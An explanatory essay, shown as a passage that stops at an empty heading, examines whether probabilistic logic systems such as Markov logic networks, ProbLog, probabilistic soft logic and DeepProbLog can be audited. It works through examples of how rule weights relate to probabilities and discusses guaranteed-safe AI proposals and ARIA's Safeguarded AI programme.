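# Do Probabilistic Logic Hybrids Deliver the Transparency That Alignment Researchers Hope For?

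## What are probabilistic logic hybrids, and what transparency is hoped for from them?

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, see probabilistic logic hybrids as a way to build AI that outsiders can audit. Such a system stores its knowledge as readable rules and derives its answers from them, so these researchers hope an inspector could find out what it treats as true and why it gave a particular answer.

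A probabilistic logic hybrid draws conclusions from logical rules that carry weights or probabilities, and at least one of its components is learned from data. The learned part may be as small as the numbers on the rules or as large as a neural network that turns a photograph into a statement the rules can use. An audit is an inspection that lets an outsider establish which statements a system treats as probable and why it gave an answer. Large neural networks are hard to audit because their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that have no meaning individually.

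Logic and probability developed separately in AI research. Domingos and Lowd (2019) explain in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* that logical AI could express complicated relations among things but failed when data were noisy, while statistical AI handled noise but described a fixed list of variables, so a model of one social network had to be rebuilt for a larger one. Statistical relational learning tries to combine the strengths of both by learning probabilistic models of objects and their relations, usually in the form of rules. Its main languages include Markov logic, ProbLog and probabilistic soft logic, and the number attached to a rule or fact means something different in each. A small example in any of them can be worked out with arithmetic alone.

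### Markov logic

In logic, the rule that smoking causes cancer can be written Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x), where x stands for any person and the arrow means "if … then". As a strict law it is false, because many smokers never get cancer, and strict logic does not allow for laws that only mostly hold. A world that breaks even one rule of a logical knowledge base is impossible, and a knowledge base that contains a contradiction implies every statement. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) attaches a numeric weight to each formula, so that a world that breaks a formula becomes less probable instead of impossible.

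A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every statement the system can express. Grounding means replacing a rule's variables with particular objects, and researchers use the same word for each rule that results. If Anna is the only person around, the smoking rule has one grounding, Smokes(Anna) ⇒ Cancer(Anna). The system can express two statements about her, which makes four possible worlds. The probability of a world is

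P(world) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and nᵢ is the number of groundings of rule i that are true in that world. Z is the sum of exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ) over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Richardson and Domingos give the smoking rule a weight of 1.5. With that single rule, and Anna alone, the four worlds come out like this:

| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | Rule holds | exp(1.5 × n) | Probability |
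|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 4.482 | 0.310 |
| no | yes | yes | 4.482 | 0.310 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 0.069 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.482 | 0.310 |

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so both worlds in which Anna does not smoke satisfy the rule. Only the world in which she smokes and is healthy violates it. Z is 3 × 4.482 + 1, or 14.445.

Suppose that Anna smokes. Two worlds remain, and the probability that she has cancer is 4.482 / (4.482 + 1) = 0.818. For a network with one such rule and one object, Richardson and Domingos derive the general form 1 / (1 + e^−w). A weight of 0 gives 0.5, so the rule has no effect. A weight of 3 gives 0.953, and as the weight grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 and the rule becomes strict logic again. The weight is the log odds between a world that satisfies the rule and one that breaks it, other things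 being equal, so a weight of 1.5 makes the first world e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as the second. When several rules mention smoking, other things are seldom equal, and Richardson and Domingos warn that weights and probabilities then no longer match one to one.

A model like this supports two kinds of inference. Marginal inference computes the probability of a statement by adding up the probabilities of the possible worlds in which it is true. If we don't know whether Anna smokes, the probability that she has cancer is 0.62, the sum over the two worlds in which she has it. Given that she smokes, it is 0.818. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable world given the evidence. If Anna smokes, that is the world in which she has cancer. MAP inference outputs only that world, without showing how close the others were in probability.

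The same example includes a second rule, with weight 1.1, that if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does. With Bob added, the system can express eight statements: two about smoking, two about cancer and four about who is friends with whom (the language also allows for being friends with oneself). That makes 256 worlds. With a hundred people there are 10,200 statements, but the same two lines of text still specify the whole model. This compactness is a large part of the appeal to anyone hoping to audit it.

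Richardson and Domingos tried the language on the University of Washington's computer science department. They asked four of its members to write down rules about how the department worked, without showing them the data, and this produced 96 formulas. The rules said, for example, that students are not professors, that a student has at most one adviser, and that if a student is an author of a paper, so is the student's adviser. Such rules are usually true but sometimes false, and the merged set contradicted itself, which would have made a strictly logical system unusable. The department's 2,707 objects (people, courses, papers, projects and so on) allowed 4,106,841 possible statements, of which 3,380 were true.

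Anyone in that department could have read the 96 formulas and disputed them, but the model they generate is too large for anyone to read. It also has too many possible worlds to sum over directly, so a system of this size has to approximate.

### ProbLog

ProbLog puts the uncertainty somewhere else. It is a logic programming language, which means that a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows from them. In ProbLog some of the facts carry probabilities, independently of one another, and the rules derive everything else. The running example of Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, cut down to its core, has four lines:

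```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
```

The sign ":-" means "if". On any night, the chance of a burglary is 0.1 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.2. Either one sets off the alarm.

Each assignment of true or false to the uncertain facts gives one possible world. A burglary and an earthquake on the same night have probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, a burglary alone 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, an earthquake alone 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and neither 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The alarm rings if either event happens, so P(alarm) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.30, which is too high because it counts the world with both events twice.

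In the full example, two neighbours, John and Mary, each hear a ringing alarm with probability 0.7 and call if they hear it. John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.196. A burglary and a call from John together have probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the probability of a burglary given his call is 0.07 / 0.196 = 0.357. MAP inference on the same evidence returns the single most probable world, in which there is an earthquake but no burglary, and Mary also hears the alarm. A homeowner who saw only that world would not learn that the chance of a burglary is better than one in three.

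Fierens and colleagues derive the 0.357 in three steps. First, they keep only the groundings that bear on the question, leaving out Mary because there is no evidence about what she heard or did. Next, they turn the remaining rules into one formula, under which John calls exactly when he hears the alarm and there has been a burglary or an earthquake. Finally, they attach the probabilities to the facts in the formula and add up the weights of all the ways to make it true. An auditor could check each step by hand.

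But the auditor would need to know that rules that look alike mean different things in ProbLog and in Markov logic. ProbLog treats everything that the rules do not make true as false, so under the two alarm rules, the alarm rings if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. A world with a burglary and a silent alarm has probability zero. The Markov logic rule Burglary ⇒ Alarm allows the alarm to ring without a cause, and if the rule's weight is finite, it also allows a burglary with a silent alarm. Fierens and colleagues illustrate the difference with the rule "a if b", which allows three worlds in ordinary logic but, as the only rule in a logic program, allows just the one in which both a and b are false.

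### Probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) is a weighted-rule language in which statements have truth values anywhere from 0 to 1. In *A Short Introduction to Probabilistic Soft Logic*, Kimmig, Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule, with weight 0.8, that people vote for the party their spouse votes for, and another, with weight 0.3, that people vote for the party their friends vote for. Suppose "Ben is married to Ada" has truth value 1, "Ada votes for the party" has 0.9, and "Ben votes for the party" has 0.3. PSL computes the truth of "X and Y" as X + Y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so the "if" part of the spouse rule has the value 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. A rule is satisfied when its "then" part is at least as true as its "if" part. Here the "then" part falls short by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is called the rule's distance to satisfaction.

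For every grounding, PSL multiplies the distance by the rule's weight. It then adds up the products, and the larger the total, the less probable the assignment of truth values. Ben's disagreement with Ada adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the total. The same disagreement with a friend would add 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

PSL's advantage is speed. Finding the most probable world for weighted rules over true and false is NP-hard, so in practice no known method solves every large case quickly. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2017) show in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* that the same task in PSL is always a convex optimisation, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They report accuracy comparable to that of similar true-or-false models, on much larger data.

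In return, the user can no longer read PSL's truth values as probabilities. Two statements with truth value 0.5 have a conjunction with truth value 0, whereas two independent events with probability 0.5 happen together a quarter of the time. According to Bach and colleagues, whether the values represent degrees of belief, confidences or rankings depends on the application. Domingos and Lowd also object that many weak pieces of evidence do not combine into strong evidence in PSL, even when they are independent.

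How the penalty is calculated can matter as much as the rules. Bach and colleagues imagine two rival statements whose truth values may not add up to more than 1, with evidence of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. If the penalty is the distance from the evidence, any value from 0.4 to 0.9 for the better-supported statement is equally good, including values that perversely put it below its rival. If the penalty is the distance squared, the only solution is 0.65 and 0.35. An auditor who read the two rules but didn't notice whether the penalty was squared would not know which result to expect.

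### Neural predicates

In all of these examples, people chose the symbols and supplied the facts, whereas a camera supplies pixels. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connected pixels to symbols with the neural predicate, a logical statement such as "this image shows a 3" whose probability comes from a neural network. The network's output replaces a number like the 0.1 in front of burglary, and the rest of ProbLog stays the same.

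Their standard task is to add two handwritten digits, each given as an image. In effect, the system has one rule, which says that the sum of two images is Z if the first shows the digit X, the second shows the digit Y, and Z is X + Y. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 2, and the second image 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. The sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5, which has probability 0.72, or 2 and 6, which has probability 0.02. The answer "8" therefore has probability 0.74. This is again marginal inference, a sum over possible worlds, with a neural network supplying the probabilities of the basic facts.

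The training was notable because Manhaeve and colleagues never told the network which digit an image showed. They gave it pairs of images labelled with their sum, and used the rule to turn errors in the sum into corrections to the digit predictions. A smaller example of theirs shows how this works. A player tosses two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if at least one coin lands heads or the ball is red. At some point in training, the network estimates the chance of heads at 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the chance of a red ball is 0.5. The probability of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. If the network raised its estimate for the first coin slightly, the probability of winning would rise by 0.4 times as much, compared with only 0.05 times for the second coin. The logical side of the program computes these slopes, and the usual training procedure for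 neural networks uses them to adjust the network.

A conventional network for the same task has to sort each pair of images into one of 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, without being given the rule for addition. With the rule in place, the digit recogniser also works on numbers of several digits without further training.

Manhaeve and colleagues describe the two sides of the program as each "treating the other as a black box". This is good engineering, because any network with suitable outputs will fit, but it also limits how far an auditor can inspect the program. The auditor can read the addition rule and recompute the 0.74, but the derivation ends at "the first image shows a 3, probability 0.9", which is the output of an ordinary neural network. Since training rewards only correct sums, the network might even learn to use its outputs with meanings other than the intended ones, a failure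 that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

### Where the hope comes from

Much of the later discussion rests on a comparison made by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. They wrote that it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, a complicated neural network reached its judgement, whereas a learning algorithm that uses decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection". A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A common textbook example models a burglar alarm.

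Luke Muehlhauser took up the remark in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He sets out what he calls a common view, without quite endorsing it. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but a system that people can inspect allows further checks. Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, and the most capable methods tend to be among the least transparent. To support the case for logic, he cites a 1988 text by Galliers, who argued that a theory written as logical axioms is open to examination because each statement has one precise meaning and a reader can look for inconsistencies. In ordinary program code, Galliers thought, the important properties are often implicit in the whole and nobody can isolate the effect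 of a part. Muehlhauser concluded that if the common view is right, people who care about safe AI should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent.

He then raised doubts, which have held up better than the view itself. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether the same would be true of 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. At that size, he suggested, the Bayesian network might even be easier to understand, because an inspector can at least query it for the probability of a statement. In a footnote he added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. He also wondered whether "logic-based" and "Bayesian" are the right categories, since either kind of system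 can express the same probabilistic model of the world. Finally, he asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. As a warning about interfaces, he cited Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a ship's weapons system displayed information unclearly.

Probabilistic logic hybrids address some of these complaints. An inspector can query a Markov logic network or a ProbLog program for the probability of any statement it can express, which addresses the complaint about large rule sets. Its predicates also usually have names, which addresses the complaint about anonymous nodes. But the name of a neural predicate is just a label that a programmer chose, and the question about scale still applies fully to the hybrids.

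Eleven years after the MIRI post, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, revived the hope in a more ambitious form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argued that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with quantitative guarantees, much as engineers provide for aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing alone cannot supply these guarantees. The paper points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

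Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 0.37. With an error rate of one in a million it is 0.999. Somebody therefore has to establish how good the model is, and the authors sort the ways of building one by how much safety each would give if it worked:

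| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see into |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models; people test whether it gives enough credence to models that experts have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full |
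| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

At Level 3, readable models are a requirement rather than a hope. This level uses probabilistic causal models, which represent what would happen, and how probably, if someone intervened, and it specifies that they are "fully audited by human domain experts". People therefore have to understand the model itself, whereas at Level 2 they compare the learned model with what they already know.

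The same paper also rates safety specifications on a separate scale from 0 to 7. At Level 4, the specification uses probabilistic logic at the top and uninterpreted neural components to connect human concepts with physical states of affairs. DeepProbLog has the same structure, except that its neural components recognize digits rather than a concept like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues place Level 4 one step below a specification that an AI has assembled entirely from parts audited by people. In ranking it lower, they concede that a logical top layer does not by itself make the whole specification open to inspection.

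One way to build a world model that is both rich and readable, according to the paper, is to have large language models write probabilistic programs. These programs might be interpretable by default because the language models learned from code that humans wrote, but the authors expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. Another way is to learn a distribution over many candidate theories, an approach that Bengio has since developed under the name Scientist AI. The authors doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose to avoid this problem by listing a range of things people might do and requiring the verifier to cover all of them.

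They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model at all by saying that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is fair, but an explicit assumption helps only if someone can read it, understand it and notice if it is wrong. The definition of Level 3 assumes that experts can do this for a model of realistic size, which is an empirical question.

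Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), to turn these ideas into working technology. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the original plan was to demonstrate AI working in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". But frontier AI advanced faster than the planners had expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers began to seem less likely. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for fine-tuning machine learning models into tools for formal modelling and verification, dropped a planned second call for applications in physical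 infrastructure, and turned to cybersecurity first. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Probabilistic logic still has a place in ARIA's programme. *Funded projects* lists a theory project on probabilistic logic at Tallinn University of Technology and another on the analysis of probabilistic programs at the University of Kent. Human auditing also remains a goal after the programme's change of course. Ammann writes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must understand and audit these carefully. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A programme that funds such tools accepts that writing something in a formal language does not make it clear to the people who must approve it.

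Interest in readable systems persists partly because AI agents now write software faster than people can verify it. Ammann expects this gap to spread to science, engineering and decision-making.

### What an audit needs

An outsider can learn what beliefs a probabilistic logic hybrid encodes, and why it produced an answer, only if five conditions hold. The word "transparent" covers all five, but each can fail separately, and any one failure can mislead an auditor who has checked the other four.

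1. A person can read each rule and each number. The 0.1 in front of burglary passes easily, since it is the probability of a burglary. A weight of 1.5 on one Markov logic rule among many is harder to put into words.

2. The symbols mean what they say. The addition rule is beyond reproach, but it tells an auditor something about digits only if the network's "3" really picks out threes.

3. The probability that the system reports is the one that its rules imply. Anyone can confirm that the burglar alarm rings with probability 0.28. A model with four million statements reports whatever its approximation arrives at.

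4. The explanation reports what actually produced the answer. A faithful explanation does this whether or not it sounds plausible, and a plausible one may leave out most of what counted, as the homeowner with the earthquake story would discover.

5. A person can check the explanation in reasonable time. Four lines of ProbLog take a minute. Level 3 of the guaranteed-safe scheme asks experts to do the same for a model of whatever part of the world the AI can affect.

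## Does the weight on a rule tell you what the system believes?

A Markov logic network pairs each formula with a numerical weight. A reader can dispute the formula, but the weight is harder to judge. Authors usually describe it as a measure of strength. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), for example, states that the weights "represent the strength of each constraint" and that higher weights have more influence. This is accurate, but except in very small networks, an auditor cannot tell from a constraint's strength what probability the network assigns to anything. This would be true even if a person had deliberately set every weight by hand, so the problem does not depend on how weights are fitted to data.

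### What a weight of 1.5 means

If the smoking rule has weight 1.5 and Anna is the only person, the log-odds formula gives a probability of 0.818 that she has cancer given that she smokes. The probability that the rule itself is true is higher, 0.931, because the rule also holds in both worlds where she doesn't smoke. With a weight of 0, it would still be true with probability 0.75, since three of the four worlds satisfy it. So even with one person, it would be wrong to report that the system is 82% sure of the rule.

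The rule also lowers the probability that Anna smokes. Without the rule, that probability is 0.5. With it, the probability is 0.379, because one of the two worlds in which she smokes has become less probable. Nobody who writes down that smoking causes cancer means that fewer people smoke. Richardson and Domingos recommend adding each predicate to the network as a separate formula with its own weight, to account for how common the predicate is. The other weights can then express how the predicates depend on one another. An extra weight of 0.49 brings Anna's probability of smoking back to 0.5. On its own, a weight of 0.49 on "Anna smokes" would mean a probability of 0.62, so a reader still has to interpret the two weights together.

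Richardson and Domingos acknowledge that a weight can be read as log-odds only "other things being equal". If a formula shares variables (grounded statements such as Smokes(Anna)) with other formulas, "as will typically be the case", it may be impossible to reverse its truth value without also changing theirs. Changing Smokes(Anna), for example, may break the rule that smoking causes cancer and repair the rule that friends have similar habits. Weights and probabilities therefore stop matching one to one, which by their account is normal in a network with several rules.

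They add that the probabilities of all the formulas together determine all the weights, so the weights collectively encode those probabilities. That is a fair reply, and an auditor could compute the probability of every formula and read those instead of the weights. But each probability depends on the whole network, so the auditor needs a working inference procedure and can no longer judge a formula just by reading it.

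### Rules that pull against each other

Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, in *Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic*, give an example with three rules:

| Weight | Rule |
|---|---|
| infinite | Antarctic birds are birds |
| 10 | Birds fly |
| 5 | Antarctic birds do not fly |

Suppose Tweety is an antarctic bird. A world in which Tweety flies satisfies the second rule and breaks the third, so it scores 10. A world in which Tweety stays on the ground scores 5. The odds are e^10 to e^5, so the probability that Tweety flies is 1 / (1 + e^−5), or 0.993. For a bird from anywhere else, it is 1 / (1 + e^−10), or 0.99995. The third rule raises the chance that a bird is flightless from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 149. As Kuželka and colleagues point out, the rule here only makes antarctic birds less likely to fly than birds in general, though it may look like a statement that they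 cannot fly.

A weight of 5 is large enough that the third rule alone would give an antarctic bird a 0.0067 probability of flying. When the general rule also applies, the probability depends on the difference between the two weights, which appears on neither line. Suppose an editor decided that the network gave birds too high a probability of flying and lowered the general rule's weight from 10 to 2. Ordinary birds would then fly with probability 0.88, which seems a modest correction. But the probability for antarctic birds would drop from 0.993 to 0.047, even though the rule about them hadn't changed.

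The same arithmetic appears in an example by Thimm, in *Coherence and Compatibility of Markov Logic Networks*. There are three objects. A general rule with weight 2 says that every object has the property A, and a second formula, with weight −5, concerns the first object only. By the log-odds reading, the general rule means a probability of 0.881 and the exception means 0.0067. For the first object the weights add up to −3, and its actual probability is 0.047, which matches neither number. (A later passage of the paper misprints it as 0.041.)

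Thimm turned this mismatch into a test that an auditor could run. For each formula, the procedure works out the probability that the formula would have if it were the only one in the network. It then computes the probability that each grounding has in the full network, and measures the distance between the two. The last step combines these distances into one number and subtracts it from 1. A score of 1 means that every weight can be read at face value. In the example, the largest gap is between 0.881 and 0.047, so a score based on the worst case is about 0.17. (Thimm prints 0.16, the value that follows from the misprinted figure.)

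The score depends heavily on how the distances are combined. Averaging over each rule's groundings and then taking the worse rule's result gives the same network a score of 0.72. With 14 objects instead of three, and still only one exception, this score rises to 0.94, while the worst-case score stays at 0.17. Thimm regards the rise as reasonable, because one exception matters less among many objects that follow the rule. An auditor worried about the exception would prefer the worst-case score.

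The measure also reveals contradictions that an inspector who only queries the network would miss. Suppose a network contains two formulas, A and not-A, each with a high weight of 10. The probability of A is 0.5, the same as in an empty network. The contradictory network scores 0.5 on Thimm's worst-case measure, while the empty one scores 1.

Contradictions of this kind are likely when several people contribute rules, as the four volunteers in Washington did. In Thimm's example, one expert writes that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not, and gives both rules a weight of 1.85. Taken alone, each weight corresponds to a probability of 0.95 that the rule holds, and the pair has a coherence of 0.98. A second expert adds that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The two rules now cancel out, so Nixon is a pacifist with probability 0.5, and coherence falls to 0.55. Merging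 the rules causes no error, because a Markov logic network with finite weights always defines a probability distribution, even when its rules conflict.

Thimm suggests using the coherence score to locate faults. If a network gives strange answers but its coherence is high, a weight is probably wrong. If its coherence is low, the engineer should look for formulas that interfere with one another. A network with low coherence and sensible answers may still go wrong when extended. This advice is useful for small networks, but computing the score requires a separate probability for every grounding of every formula, and Thimm found exact calculation feasible only for small examples. The standard software, Alchemy, could not compute the probability of an arbitrary formula. Thimm therefore added a new statement defined as equivalent to the formula, but found that the addition could change the probabilities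 of other formulas, which in theory it should not.

A low coherence score also reflects how someone wrote the network rather than the probabilities it defines. Thimm proves that any probability distribution can be represented by a perfectly coherent Markov logic network, but that network may need different formulas, which people may not find natural.

### The same weight with more objects

A rule's weight counts once for every grounding. Richardson and Domingos give a weight of 2.3 to the rule that friendless people smoke. Other things being equal, a world with one friendless non-smoker is about ten times less probable than a world with none, and a world with ten is about ten billion times less probable. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the number of objects, which is not given in the network's text.

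The effect is easy to calculate for a single rule, P(x,y) ⇒ Q(x), with weight w, where P(x,y) means "y vouches for x" and Q(x) means "x is reliable". In this example, n people might vouch for a given person x, and nobody yet knows which of them have.

If x is reliable, the rule holds for every y, whether or not y vouches. Each y contributes two possibilities with a factor of e^w each, so together the worlds in which x is reliable have the weight (2e^w)^n. If x is unreliable, a y who does not vouch satisfies the rule and contributes e^w, while a y who does vouch breaks it and contributes 1. Those worlds together have the weight (1 + e^w)^n. Dividing the first total by the sum of both gives

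P(Q(x)) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + e^w) / (2e^w))^n)

The fraction inside is less than 1 for any positive weight, so its nth power shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the probability climbs towards 1:

| Weight | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.978 | over 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

The number of objects can affect the probability more than the weight does. If only one person could vouch for x, even an infinite weight could not raise the probability that x is reliable above two thirds, but with a hundred people, a weight of 0.1 raises it to 0.992. Oddly, with ten people and a weight of 1, the probability is 0.978 before we know whether anyone vouches for x, and it falls to 0.5 if we learn that none of them does.

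In *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) use this rule to explain why networks with weights learned on a small data set do badly on a large one. They ran tests on artificial populations with two rules, that smoking leads to cancer and that friends have similar smoking habits. They trained on populations of 20 to 100 people and tested on populations of 50 to 1,000. All methods did equally well on the smaller test sets. As the test populations grew, accuracy dropped drastically both for ordinary Markov logic and for an earlier repair that adjusts weights to the size of the domain.

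To fix this, Mittal and colleagues divide each weight by the largest number of groundings that any one statement in the rule takes part in. For the vouching rule, that is n, the number of vouchers. With w = 1, the probability that x is reliable is then 0.594 for one voucher, 0.620 for ten and 0.622 for a hundred. As n grows, the probability approaches 1 / (1 + e^(−w/2)), so the weight again has a stable meaning, at least for this statement. In their experiment, they saw much less loss of accuracy on large populations with this change.

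The repair can fail when the statements in a rule have different numbers of connections. "x is reliable" takes part in n groundings of the vouching rule, but "y vouches for x" takes part in only one, so dividing the rule's weight by n leaves the second statement with almost no influence. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, gives two examples. In the rule P ⇒ R(x), where P is a single fact about the world and R a property of each object, the probability of R(x) tends to one half as the number of objects grows, whatever the weight and with or without the repair. In a formula that joins P, Q(x) and R(x,y), the probability of Q(x) tends to 1 in ordinary Markov logic and to one half in the repaired version, again whatever the weight. Weitkämper concludes that no single scaling factor suits all the statements in a formula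 when their connections are of different orders.

Weitkämper's alternative is to give rules a direction. In relational logistic regression, each rule influences one designated statement, so the scaling only has to suit that statement. The limiting probabilities then do depend on the weights, and Weitkämper supplies an algorithm to compute them. Scaling also changes what a rule means, because its effect depends on the proportion of a person's friends who smoke rather than the number. The right choice depends on the subject and on how the data were collected, so an auditor would have to know which one the modeller intended.

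Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, shows that the probability of a rule holding without exception can depend on the number of objects in the domain as well as on the rule's weight. The example is a rule that x is not linked to every one of several other objects. In its shortest form, it says that x is not linked to both y and z, which is similar to the Washington department's rule that a student has at most one adviser. For a fixed number of objects, the probability that the rule holds without exception approaches 1 as the weight grows, but for a fixed weight, however large, it approaches 0 as the number of objects grows.

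A large population offers many opportunities for a single exception, so this result is less bad than it sounds. Koponen also proves a theorem about how many exceptions to expect. For this rule, it implies that in a large enough population the share of cases that break the rule is almost certainly tiny, whatever the positive weight. Networks with weights of 0.01 and 10 will therefore both end up with a rule that nearly always holds and is almost never free of exceptions, even though an auditor would expect the two weights to represent very different degrees of confidence.

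Weights do not always lose their influence in this way. For networks that describe a single property of objects, with no relations and no quantifiers inside the formulas, Koponen proves that the weights determine what share of a large population has the property. In one example, pairs of objects of which exactly one has the property receive weight 2, and pairs of which neither has it receive weight 1. As the population grows, the share with the property approaches one third. With only six objects, the probability that exactly two have the property is already 0.82. The share can be predicted by finding the maximum of a polynomial, but few readers would get from weights of 2 and 1 to one third without doing the calculation.

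Koponen doubts that rescaling can be a general answer, because no known method makes the weights matter in every case, some networks don't need rescaling, and it is unclear what would make any particular rescaling the right one. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) add to this doubt in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, which studies networks over objects that have colours and are joined by arrows. On large domains, these networks show three kinds of behaviour, and arbitrarily small changes in the weights can be enough to produce all three, even with the formulas held fixed. Near a point where the behaviour changes, an auditor who rounded a weight to two decimal places could therefore be describing a different system. Dividing the weights by the number of objects leaves only one kind of behaviour, but the weights then become unimportant in the limit.

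### Translating the weights into rules that can be read

Kuželka and colleagues accept that the weights are hard to read and propose translating them into possibilistic logic, where each formula has a level of certainty and the levels only rank the formulas. A formula at a higher level takes priority over any number of formulas at lower levels. If the evidence contradicts the formulas, a reader works down from the highest level and stops before the first level that would introduce a contradiction. The reader ignores every formula from that level down, including those that had no part in the conflict.

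In Markov logic, by contrast, two small weights can add up to more than a larger one. The translation does this adding in advance. One of their examples, with words in place of the letters, has three rules. If Anna is at work, her phone is on (weight 5). If she is at work, she is at her desk (weight 5). If she is at work during a fire drill, she is not at her desk (weight 10). The translation keeps these rules at levels 5, 5 and 10 and adds two more. At level 10, if Anna is at work, her phone is on or she is at her desk, because a world that breaks this rule also breaks both weight-5 rules. At level 15, if she is at work during a drill, her phone is on or she is not at her desk.

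Suppose there is a drill. The rules at levels 15 and 10 are compatible, but level 5 would imply that Anna is at her desk, so the reader stops at level 10. The drill rule implies that she is not at her desk. Under the added rule, her phone is on or she is at her desk, so her phone must be on. Without the added rule, the reader would have lost the conclusion about the phone along with the rest of level 5.

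Kuželka and colleagues prove that the translated rules yield exactly the conclusions of MAP inference, which are the statements true in all of the most probable worlds. An auditor can therefore trace the consequences of these rules with ordinary logic. For the antarctic birds, the translation would contain the rule that antarctic birds fly, which anyone who knows about penguins would immediately object to.

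Translation can also expose unwritten assumptions. In another of their examples, birds fly (weight 10), antarctic things do not (1), heavy things do not (10), and anything with a jet pack does (100). One of the ten resulting rules is that birds are not heavy, because a heavy bird must break either the bird rule or the heavy-things rule, so the most probable worlds contain no heavy birds. If someone then adds evidence that Tweety is a heavy bird, the two weights of 10 cancel out and the network supports no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. A modeller who meant heavy birds not to fly would find the mistake here.

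The drawback is size, because the basic method makes one rule for every combination of the original rules, leaving out those that are trivially true. Three rules have seven combinations and twenty have more than a million. These are grounded rules, so a network with many objects starts from a far larger number. Kuželka and colleagues state that exponential growth is unavoidable in general if the translation has to be right for all evidence. They offer shorter translations for restricted evidence, such as when the user supplies at most four facts, and they make use of the interchangeability of many objects. For a network with two soft rules about smoking and friendship, the result has nine rules. One is that if two people smoke, at least one of them has cancer, and it ranks above the rule that any given smoker has cancer.

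Nine rules are few enough to read, but Kuželka and colleagues demonstrate the method on small examples and do not test whether it helps readers understand a network better. The translation also has the limits of MAP inference. It preserves the order of the possible worlds but discards how much their probabilities differ, so it would produce the same rule whether an antarctic bird flies with probability 0.993 or 0.51.

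### Writing probabilities instead of weights

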